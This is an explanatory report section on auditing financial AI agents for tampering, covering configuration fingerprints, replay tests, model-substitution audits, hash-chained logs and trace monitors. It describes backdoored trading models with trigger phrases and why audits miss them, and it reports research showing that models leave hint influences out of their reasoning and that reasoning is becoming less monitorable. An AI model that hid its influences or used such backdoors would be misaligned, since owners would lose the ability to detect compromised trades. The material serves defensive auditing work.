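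## How can a changed configuration or a swapped model be noticed?

Someone who changes an agent's configuration can manipulate its decisions even when the news it reads is accurate and its tools work. The table lists what an intruder could change in the account from the 40-share trace, and what the owner might then see in later traces.

| What changes | Example | Possible sign in the traces |
|---|---|---|
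| System prompt | "Sell if solvency is in doubt" becomes "sell after any bad news" | Sales after trivial headlines |
| Risk limits | The maximum order rises from 2,500 to 25,000 dollars | An order above 2,500 dollars |
| Permissions | The agent may now withdraw cash | A withdrawal |
| Tool list | A second order tool appears | Calls to a tool nobody approved |
| Model version | A cheaper model answers under the same name | Different wording, tool choices or decisions |
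| Fine-tuned weights | Someone has trained the model further | Possibly none until a particular input arrives |

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets, and fine-tuning is further training that adjusts them.

An owner who runs the agent on their own server can compare each setting with the approved one. A customer whose agent runs on someone else's server may have only the traces, and then has to infer a change from what the agent did.

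### Fingerprints and signed changes

A fingerprint can cover the whole configuration in the same way as a tool description. When the owner approves the settings, a program calculates

C₀ = H(system prompt, model version, tool list, permissions, limits)

where H is the hash function, and repeats the calculation before every run. If the result differs from C₀, the program refuses to start the agent. Storing a separate fingerprint for each setting also lets the owner see at once whether the prompt or the order limit has changed.

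Owners change settings for good reasons too, so the program needs a way to recognise an approved change. The owner can write a record containing the new fingerprint, the date and the reason, and sign it with a private key. The program accepts a new fingerprint only with a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the agent's control panel could still rewrite the system prompt, but couldn't sign the new version unless the key was stored there.

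A signature shows who approved a change, but the change may still be a mistake. Bankr's developers left out the rule against Grok's replies, and they could have signed the faulty version without noticing. A second person who reads the differences between the old and new settings is more likely to spot an omission.

The program should take the fingerprint from the request sent to the model, because a settings file or a log can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the logs for two Claude models recorded a temperature of zero (temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word), but the requests had left that setting out, so the models had run with the provider's default.

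Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, logged the software versions, sampling settings and a digest of the model for every run. An owner can compute a digest of the model's weights only if they have them. Someone who rents a model can compute a digest only of its name, but the provider, or a router in between, could answer with a different model under that name.

### Knight Capital's missed server

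In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because one of its servers was running the wrong software. No attacker was involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, describes the failure.

Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to.

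The eighth server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

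Knight had received a warning. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. While the orders were going out, staff also removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

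The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the losses. A program could do this by comparing the fingerprint of the code on each server with the fingerprint of the approved code. Comparing the servers with one another would have been less reliable, because all eight may have matched once the new code was removed.

The same applies to a financial agent that runs in several copies. If one copy has an old prompt or limit, the owner needs to check that copy, because the approved file on the developer's computer will look correct. Knight's attempted repair is also a reason to halt an agent's trading before restoring an earlier version, which may have its own faults.

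### Test cases with known answers

An owner who cannot read the settings can still give the agent invented situations and check its decisions. Each test case has fixed inputs and one clear answer under the approved instructions. For example, the agent should hold if a company with steady profits has a chief executive who postpones a speech, and sell if a verified filing shows that the company cannot repay its lenders. An agent whose prompt now favours selling after any bad news would fail the first case.

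The owner runs every case several times while the configuration is known to be sound, with the order tool disconnected, and keeps only the cases with a stable answer. A few runs are not enough to identify these cases. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent has a 73 percent chance (0.9³ + 0.1³) of giving the same answer in all of three runs. With eight runs, the chance falls to 43 percent. The owner then repeats the cases at irregular intervals and investigates any answer that differs from the stored one.

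The stored answer must be the one the approved agent actually gives, even if its instructions require a different one. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave a small model a rule to escalate any accounting difference of 1,000 cents or more. The model answered "investigate" to a difference of 2,000 cents in all three runs. The agent's owner should correct such an error before approving the agent. If they approved it anyway and stored "escalate", every later test would raise a false alarm.

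Test cases also lose their value if whoever controls the model can recognise them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentProv*, which proposes a way to audit rented models. They trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices of tools in 48 kinds of test. The small model passed as the larger one on those tests but failed on 12 kinds it had not seen. An owner should therefore keep some test cases private and write new ones from time to time.

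### Replaying decisions through the approved configuration

The owner can draw a much larger set of cases from the agent's own history by rerunning recorded decisions through a saved copy of the approved configuration. The inputs are the same as in the original run, so a different decision suggests that the agent was running under other settings. The leave-one-out replay used to find a false headline instead kept the configuration fixed and varied the inputs.

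1. Take a period when the configuration was known to be sound, replay its decisions, and count how often the result differs from the log. This is the agent's normal rate of disagreement with itself.
2. Draw a random sample of decisions from the period under suspicion.
3. Replay each one through the approved configuration, with its recorded inputs and with the order tool disconnected.
4. Count the mismatches and calculate how likely that many would be at the normal rate.

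Suppose the approved configuration disagrees with itself on 3 percent of replays, and the owner finds 9 mismatches in a sample of 100. If nothing has changed and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least 9 mismatches is

P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 9 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 100. The result is about 0.3 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The owner should then read the nine cases. If most are sales after mild bad news, where the approved configuration held the shares, somebody has probably rewritten the system prompt.

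The test misses many smaller changes. If an altered prompt raised the mismatch rate from 3 to 8 percent, a sample of 100 would contain nine or more mismatches only about 41 percent of the time. Replay can still reveal changes that trading statistics cannot. When Yan and colleagues gave their procedural agent a reversed prompt, the amount it traded hardly changed, but if the prompt changed which shares the agent bought, those purchases would appear as mismatches.

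The replayed agent must receive the tool results from the original run, because a live price feed would return today's prices. Khatchadourian points out that saved results alone are not enough, since the agent may make a request in the replay that it did not make the first time. The owner needs a rule for these requests, such as stopping the replay and counting it separately.

Unreadable answers also need a separate count. In the older experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, the program recorded a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one in the model's output. If a trading program recorded HOLD by default, a malfunctioning model would look cautious, and two malfunctions in a row would look like matching decisions.

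### How often do agents disagree with themselves?

The invented 3 percent rate may be optimistic. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic cases, half alerts about suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

| What the runs had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
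|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools called | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus each tool's inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The first row compares each run with the most common result, but a replay compares one run with another, so it would find more disagreement. If two of three runs agree on a case, 67 percent of the runs match the most common result, but two of the three possible pairs differ. On that basis, two runs of these models would reach different decisions roughly 7 to 12 percent of the time. If the normal mismatch rate is 10 percent, about two in three tests of 100 cases would show nine or more mismatches without any tampering. The owner would need about 20 mismatches for evidence as strong as nine provided before.

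Trading decisions may vary even more, as Barton and colleagues found when they required models to trade. Repeated replays reduce this noise too. If the log records a sale but the approved configuration produces a hold in every replay, that decision deserves attention even when the total count looks normal.

Comparing the whole path of tool calls would flag most clean runs, because by the same reasoning two runs of these models would follow different paths at least 73 percent of the time. Only some of those differences matter. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in three runs and decided to escalate each time. But in one run it searched for past errors with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs returned a record of 50 earlier cases. Its written reason for escalating also differed each time, which an exact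 comparison counts as a change.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models at that setting on financial tasks, 16 times per condition. Two small models produced identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5 percent of runs. They conclude that smaller models are more consistent, but five models is a small sample for a general rule. Text can also differ by one word without changing the decision.

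The remaining variation comes from rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In an experiment the paper cites, a large Qwen model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to one input in 1,000 runs.

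### Is it still the same model?

A replay can reveal a swapped model, but it needs the agent's full inputs and many decisions. Statistical tests look for the swap directly by comparing a large number of short answers. The approach goes back to Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same set of prompts many times to the service under suspicion and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. The test calculates

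D = S + R − 2B

S is the average similarity between two answers from the suspect service to the same prompt. R is the same average for two answers from the trusted copy, and B is the average for one answer from each. Suppose S and R are both 0.6. If the models are the same, B should also be about 0.6 and D should be close to zero. If B is only 0.5, D is 0.2.

To judge whether a D of 0.2 is large, a program pools the answers, then splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, typically 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than 95 percent of the values from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the models differ. This threshold sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent.

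With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of altered versions, such as models compressed to save computing costs. It also detected most fine-tuned models after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training examples were computer code and the test used text from Wikipedia. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from the original model's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

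If the owner of a closed model suspects that a router has swapped it, the developer's own service can serve as the trusted copy. If the developer itself may have changed the model, the owner can compare its current answers with answers saved on the day of approval.

#### Changed prompt or changed model?

A test of wording may react to a changed prompt even if the model is the same. Wang and colleagues gave five small models a hidden system prompt and changed nothing else. Across three versions of the prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly detected a different model in 10 of 15 cases. In three of those 10, the hidden prompt was a single space.

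*AgentProv* instead compares which tools a model chooses. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. With 20 such situations and 50 runs of each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It raised a false alarm in one of the 15 hidden-prompt cases, so the reported 7 percent false-positive rate is based on a very small sample.

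A hidden instruction compromises the agent, so an alarm from the wording test could be useful to the owner even when the model has not changed. If the wording test raises an alarm and the tool test does not, an altered prompt is a more likely cause than a changed model. However, a long prompt can affect both tests, as one did in the experiment.

Token counts offer a clue that is easier to collect. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, and providers report how many they received. Wang and colleagues compared these reports with their own counts. Consistently higher reported counts suggested that the provider had added text. An owner who stores the reported count in each trace can make the same comparison.

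#### Substitution in only some requests

A dishonest provider might use the wrong model for only some requests, which makes the average difference smaller. *AgentProv* stopped detecting substitution when the genuine model answered 40 percent of requests in one test pair and 50 percent in the other. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature, so the genuine answers dilute the evidence less. With one request in ten going to another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services.

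A deceptive provider may also adapt to the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software-based method was reliable for all users against a determined provider. It described secure hardware as the most robust solution, but the provider must install that hardware and publish a way to verify the software and weights.

#### Checking the logged text itself

The method by Karvonen and colleagues can test answers that the agent has already given. A model chooses each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who knows the seed can feed the logged input and output through a trusted copy, recreate the same random numbers, and see which token the copy would have chosen at each point. The score for a logged token is

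gap = highest total − total of the logged token

The gap is zero if the copy would have produced the same token. Suppose "hold" has a total of 5.2 in the copy, but the log records "sell". Rounding could explain the difference if the total for "sell" is 5.1, but is very unlikely to explain it if that total is 1.

Honest providers' output matched the copy's on more than 98 percent of tokens. After 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of reasoning), the test could almost perfectly distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original. Reading a finished text is also typically three to five times faster than generating it.

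The auditor needs the model's weights, so the method works for open models but not for rented closed ones. The provider also has to disclose the random seed, unless the agent runs at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect. If someone has secretly changed the system prompt, the logged text should also be a poor match for what the model would produce from the approved prompt. However, the experiments tested faults in the computation, not altered prompts.

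### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date, and then does what someone has trained it to do. For example, an attacker could train a trading model to buy a particular share whenever a certain phrase appears in the news. Developers already use this kind of training for a harmless purpose. Wang and colleagues describe schemes in which a model's owner trains it to give a set response to a secret prompt, so that the owner can later prove where a copy came from.

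A backdoored agent does nothing wrong until its trigger phrase appears, so its traces are clean before then. Yan and colleagues list backdoors among the threats to trading agents but do not test one. Their fake price server similarly returned genuine data until a preset date.

Random checks are unlikely to include the trigger phrase. If it appears in one decision in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. Even then, a replay through a clean model would show one mismatch, which is well within the normal range. Test cases are also unlikely to include the phrase, since the owner does not know what it is.

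An owner's options depend on when the backdoor entered the model. If someone substituted a backdoored version after approval, the fingerprint of its weights would differ from that of the approved model. For a rented model, Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one subject changed the model's answers on another, so the training that installs a backdoor may be detectable without the trigger. However, their experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and an attacker might try to change as little as possible.

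With an open model, the owner could also use the method of Karvonen and colleagues to check the logged text of every trade, not just a sample. This would include the run in which the trigger appeared, where a trusted copy without the backdoor would probably have chosen different words. However, there is little evidence on how well these auditing methods detect a deliberate backdoor, because the published tests mostly cover compressed, fine-tuned and substituted models.

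All of these comparisons fail if the model already had the backdoor when the owner approved it. The fingerprint matches, the trusted copy contains the same backdoor, and a replay reproduces the manipulated purchase. Replaying decisions on a model from an unrelated developer could help, because that model probably wouldn't respond to the same trigger. But different models also disagree for harmless reasons, so the owner would have to examine many differences to find one caused by the backdoor.

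The leave-one-out replay may expose the backdoor once it has caused a trade. The replay should show that the purchase depended on the headline with the trigger, even if that headline reported nothing important. If the trigger is a date, the owner would also have to change the date in the replay.

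## How far can the trace itself be believed?

A replay of a suspicious trade is only as reliable as the log it uses. If the log omits a headline that the agent read, the owner replays a different decision from the one the agent faced. Even when the log is complete and unaltered, the written reasoning in it may leave out what influenced the model's decision.

### Sound reasoning from a false headline

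In the 40-share trace, the agent wrote that insolvency outweighed one steady quarter, and it sold. The trace is probably an accurate account of the decision. The agent reasoned soundly from a false headline, so a monitor that searches the reasoning for odd goals or broken logic would find nothing wrong.

The trace is useful to an investigator because it shows which input the sale was based on. An agent that believes a planted headline has no reason to leave it out. Likewise, an agent that sells because its portfolio reader falsely shows only 800 dollars in cash will probably write that it needed to raise money.

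Other influences may never appear in the trace. A model with a backdoor could buy a share because of a trigger phrase and give ordinary reasons for the purchase. A model may also lean towards an answer because of something in its input that it doesn't mention.

### Do models disclose what swayed them?

Researchers test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then asking the question again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

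Early results suggested that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, more often describe what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

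Later that year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, led models to rely on hints more often, their reasoning still mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

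DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 percent for faithfulness in one study and 39 percent in the other, partly because the two teams used different tests. The scoring method also affects the rate. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites Young's earlier finding that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also ran the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. If an owner's agent were only as faithful as Seed-1.6-Flash, its reasoning would leave out the hint in about 60 of every 100 decisions that a hint swayed.

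Models were least likely to acknowledge consistency hints (35.5 percent). In Chen and colleagues' version of the test, which Young followed, such a hint makes the model appear to have already given a particular answer. The nearest equivalent in a trading agent is a saved note from an earlier run. A poisoned note might influence a sale without appearing in the reasoning, although the test used exam questions, which are a rough guide to how a model explains a trade.

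The trace's value as evidence also depends on which part of the output the owner stores. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. In either case, a trace that keeps only the agent's closing explanation loses much of the evidence. Some commercial providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so a summary may be the best record their customers can keep.

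These results make the reasoning trace more useful for finding a cause than for ruling one out. If the agent names a headline in its reasoning, the owner should check that headline first. A headline the agent doesn't name may still have affected the decision, and the owner can test that directly by replaying the decision without it.

### Are newer models harder to monitor?

A model's written reasoning can help a monitor even if it doesn't fully explain the decision. Researchers therefore also study monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The observer may use the model's reasoning, its actions or its internal activity.

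In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The model card also reported that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths.

OpenAI explains in its safety overview for Astra that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid monitoring. Across OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These results matter less for information injection than for an agent with a backdoor or hostile instructions, because an agent misled by a false headline isn't concealing anything.

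OpenAI also suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is less reassuring for trading, because deciding to sell after one alarming headline could well be such a task.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measures two possible causes: how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning looks like. A model that is good at the first needs to write less down, and one that is good at the second may produce text that is a poorer guide to its decision.

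Models that were better at predicting text before further training also reasoned better without writing out their steps, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Pachocki and his colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

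Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes text through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main concern was that other companies would follow this precedent and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

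The decline seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, cites OpenAI's card for the newer Astra model, which reports that the model's reasoning was a weaker monitoring signal than its predecessor's in some tests.

After each model upgrade, an owner should therefore repeat any test of how well the agent's reasoning reveals the causes of its decisions. The inputs, tool calls and orders in a trace don't depend on the model's account of itself, so they remain useful even if the reasoning becomes less informative.

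### Putting the log out of reach

Those records help only if nobody has changed them. An intruder who controls the agent's computer can usually edit any file on it, including the log. The simplest protection is to keep the log in append-only storage on another system, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

The agent's program sends each trace entry to the store with a login that can only add entries. Someone who takes over the agent can then write false entries but can't remove the earlier ones, which may show how the attack began. The store also needs a different administrator from the agent's, because an intruder who obtained a shared administrator login could delete everything.

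The program should log an order before sending it to the broker. If it logs the order afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a trade with no log entry, which looks the same as a deleted entry.

#### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain exposes changes even if someone does get into the store. Each entry is stored with a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

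hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Real hash functions produce values too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It takes the main figure x from each entry and calculates

hₙ = remainder of (3 × hₙ₋₁ + 7 × xₙ) divided by 97, starting from h₀ = 0

Suppose a share trades at 50 dollars, but a hijacked price feed quotes 20 and the agent sells.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Portfolio reader: 40 shares | 3 × 0 + 7 × 40 = 280 | 86 |
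| 2. Price feed: 20 dollars | 3 × 86 + 7 × 20 = 398 | 10 |
| 3. Order: sell 40 shares | 3 × 10 + 7 × 40 = 310 | 19 |

To hide the false quote, the intruder later changes the price in entry 2 to 50. Anyone who recalculates the chain now gets different results:

| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portfolio reader: 40 shares | 3 × 0 + 7 × 40 = 280 | 86 | 86 |
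| 2. Price feed: 50 dollars | 3 × 86 + 7 × 50 = 608 | 10 | 26 |
| 3. Order: sell 40 shares | 3 × 26 + 7 × 40 = 358 | 19 | 67 |

If someone changes the second entry, the third hash no longer matches, even though nobody touched the third entry. In a log with 10,000 entries, the same change would alter every later hash.

The intruder could also recalculate the hashes and store 26 and 67, since the formula isn't secret. So the owner needs a copy of the latest hash in a place the intruder can't reach, such as an account with another company. If the copy is 19 and the log ends in 67, someone has changed the log. The copy also reveals whether entries have been removed from the end of the log. Without it, an intruder could delete entry 3 unnoticed, because the remaining chain would be valid and end in 10.

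Entries added since the last copy remain unprotected, so the program should copy the hash often. It also needs a stronger hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256. The toy version has only 97 possible values, so many different logs share the same hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

#### False and missing entries

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true. In the example, it protects the false quote of 20 dollars as well as it would an accurate one. The preserved quote is still useful, because the owner can compare it with another price source and discover the hijacked feed.

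An intact chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the program had never recorded the price, the two remaining entries, the portfolio reading and the order, would still form a valid chain. To find such gaps, the owner needs a record kept by someone else, such as the number of requests on the model provider's bill or the broker's list of orders.

Digital signatures have the same limits. If the private key is on the agent's computer, an intruder there can sign false entries too.

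### Signed records of earlier runs

*Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) combines signatures with a check on content. It studies agents that upload records of completed tasks (trajectories) to a shared online store, which turns them into general workflows that other agents follow. Someone who breaks into the store can delete, add, alter or reorder steps in a workflow. In tests, this reduced agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points.

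In this defence, each agent signs its trajectory before uploading it. An agent that later downloads a workflow fetches several of the signed trajectories it is based on and verifies the signatures. A language model then compares each step of the workflow with the actions recorded in those trajectories. The agent accepts a step only if enough of the trajectories support it.

The method detected 80 percent of the altered workflows on average and wrongly rejected 8 to 23 percent of sound ones, depending on the test set. The errors come from comparing the meaning of the steps, since verifying a signature is exact. Using more than about ten trajectories per step added little.

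A hijacked agent can sign a false trajectory, so Li and colleagues also filter out records that disagree with the others. They report 92.8 percent accuracy on a test set in which 90 percent of the trajectories were valid. A filter that accepted everything would have scored 90 percent, so this figure is weak evidence that the filter works. The defence also assumes that most contributing agents are honest.

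The tests used small models that are now old, on mathematics, programming and fact-checking tasks. For a trading agent, signing earlier traces would make them a safer reference for checking the agent's saved notes. Shared trajectories may be harder to use in finance, because two honest agents can trade differently for good reasons.

### Measuring the machine from outside

If an intruder controls the whole computer, even the program that sends entries to the store may be sending false ones. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two radio receivers, placed about two centimetres from the machine, to record the faint electromagnetic signals that its processor and memory emit, so the recording doesn't depend on the computer's software.

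An agent's tasks mix calculation, memory use, storage and waiting in different proportions, and the signals change accordingly. ClawGuard divides a recording into half-second windows and classifies each one as background, normal work or attack. It then combines the results into a classification of the whole recording. The equipment costs about $1,500.

ClawGuard detected all 1,650 recorded attacks and raised false alarms on about 118 of 10,150 normal recordings, a false-positive rate of 1.16 percent. But the researchers then found that one of their two radio bands had partly picked up changes in the processor's clock speed, which the operating system controls.

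Gan and colleagues chose two new bands by measurement and recorded the attacks again. ClawGuard detected 90.3 percent of the new attack recordings but correctly classified only 70 percent of the background ones, so three in ten background recordings would have caused a false alarm. The researchers consider this second test more relevant to real use, and it is the better guide to what an owner could expect.

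ClawGuard is also poor at identifying exactly what a computer is doing. Its F1 score for telling 16 ordinary tasks apart was 0.146, where 1 is perfect. The main results come from a single laptop, and the method doesn't yet transfer well to other devices or days without recalibration. Fully comparing the agent's actions with its plan would require a trusted record of that plan, stored away from the machine.

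The measurement could expose a program that secretly copies files during a trading agent's routine run. It would probably miss an order changed from 4 shares to 40, because the computer does almost the same work in both cases. It is also impractical for an agent that runs in someone else's data centre.

### Evidence from the services an agent uses

The services an agent contacts provide a cheaper independent record. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this approach in HarnessAudit, a framework for testing whether agents respect their limits. It records every tool call, every file or account an agent opens and every message between agents, and takes snapshots of the data before and after each run. The agents can't edit this evidence, and they don't see the scoring rules.

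The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance. The best of ten configurations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, scored 0.41 out of 1 overall according to the results table, although the text gives the best score as 0.32. Some agents did most of the work but broke many rules. In OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for staying within its permissions. An owner who looked only at the finished work would have missed those violations.

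Finance was among the task types where agents most often opened records outside their permitted scope. The agents were carrying out harmless requests, so the same behaviour in a real trace would be weak evidence of compromise.

Liu and colleagues could collect all this because they ran the simulated services themselves. The owner of a trading agent can take similar account snapshots through the broker, but needs each data provider's cooperation to find out what the agent requested and received.

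### When several agents keep separate logs

Even complete and accurate logs may not reveal a cause that lies in the connection between two agents. Suppose a news agent reads the false headline about insolvency and sends a trading agent the message "reduce exposure". The trading agent then sells 40 shares. Its log contains a reasonable instruction from another agent and a sale, while the news agent's log contains a headline and a message.

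If the news agent sent 30 similar messages that minute, an investigator can't tell which one led to the sale. Matching a message to the sale by time is unreliable because the two computers' clocks may differ and messages may arrive late or out of order.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists this loss of connection among 193 threats. It describes systems in which each agent's display shows that agent's own tool calls, but no display shows the whole sequence. Nguyen et al. used generative AI to help identify the threats and had an expert review them, so the list does not measure how often the problem occurs.

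A shared reference solves much of the problem of linking the two agents' logs. The news agent gives each message a unique number, and the trading agent records that number with the order. If both logs are hash chains, the trading agent can also record the hash of the news agent's entry for that message. An investigator can then trace the sale back to the message and from there to the headline.

This requires every agent in the sequence to pass the reference on, and agents that belong to different companies may not. Each company would also have to hand over its log, as xAI and Bankr would have had to do after the theft from Grok's wallet.

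### What must firms keep?

The law already requires financial firms to keep records. Three sets of rules matter most for firms whose agents trade or lend in the United States or the European Union.

| Rules | Who they cover | Main records | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Orders, accounts and business communications | Three or six years for most records |
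| MiFID II and related EU rules | Investment firms, with extra duties for algorithmic trading | Orders, transactions and software changes | Five years for orders and transactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness | Automatic logs of events | Six months, under other articles of the Act |

None of them explicitly requires a firm to keep a model's written reasoning.

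Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission comes closest to requiring the append-only store. Under amendments that took effect in January 2023, a broker-dealer can keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail that lets it recreate the original after any change.

The rule also covers communications about the firm's business, which probably include any reasoning an agent sends to a customer or an employee. It is less clear whether they include text that a model writes and only a program reads. The rule doesn't apply to retail customers, so when a Robinhood customer connects an outside agent, the broker has to keep the order, but perhaps nobody has to keep the reasoning behind it.

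Since January 2018, the MiFID II rules have required investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions, and to identify the algorithm in a transaction report if one made the investment decision. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also store every order in time sequence, including cancelled ones.

The 2017 EU regulation that requires firms to reconcile their trading logs also requires them to record when each material change to their trading software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A rewritten system prompt arguably counts as such a change, because it can alter every trade the agent makes, but the regulation predates agents built on language models. A firm that records prompt changes this way would have the dated list of approved changes that an investigator needs.

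Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud, but it doesn't include trading systems. A bank could therefore be required to keep these logs for its lending agent but not for its trading agent.

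An amending law that entered into force in July postponed the logging duty for lending systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 12 leaves largely open what the logs must contain. A lender could record the applicant's data, the model version and the decision without keeping the reasoning, and an investigator would then have to replay the application to find out what had influenced the model.

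## How do trace monitors work, and how well do they detect compromise?

Even a complete, unaltered log is of little use unread, and few owners will read one by hand, so researchers have built monitors that analyse traces automatically. Each monitor compares the agent's actions with a standard, such as the agent's past behaviour or the owner's instructions, so it can detect only attacks that make the actions depart from that standard.

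*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs. It compares logging methods by where they record (whole runs, single calls or messages between agents), what they record (such as inputs, results, reasoning and permissions), and whether they collect data inside the agent's program or intercept it as it enters and leaves. The same distinctions help an owner choose a monitor. For example, a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning will not work if the provider withholds that reasoning.

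| Approach | What the monitor needs | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of normal tool use | Order, inputs and results of tool calls | On a recorded run |
| Graph of causes | Owner's request, reasoning, tool calls and results | After someone has questioned an action |
| Language model as auditor | Owner's request and recent records of every kind | Before selected actions |
| Masked re-execution | Tool results, and a way to run the model again | Before each action |

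### Profiles of normal tool use

If a trading agent always reads its portfolio before placing an order, a monitor can learn that routine and raise an alarm when the agent departs from it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) does this using only the order of the tool calls and each call's input and output. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these, so the owner does not need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

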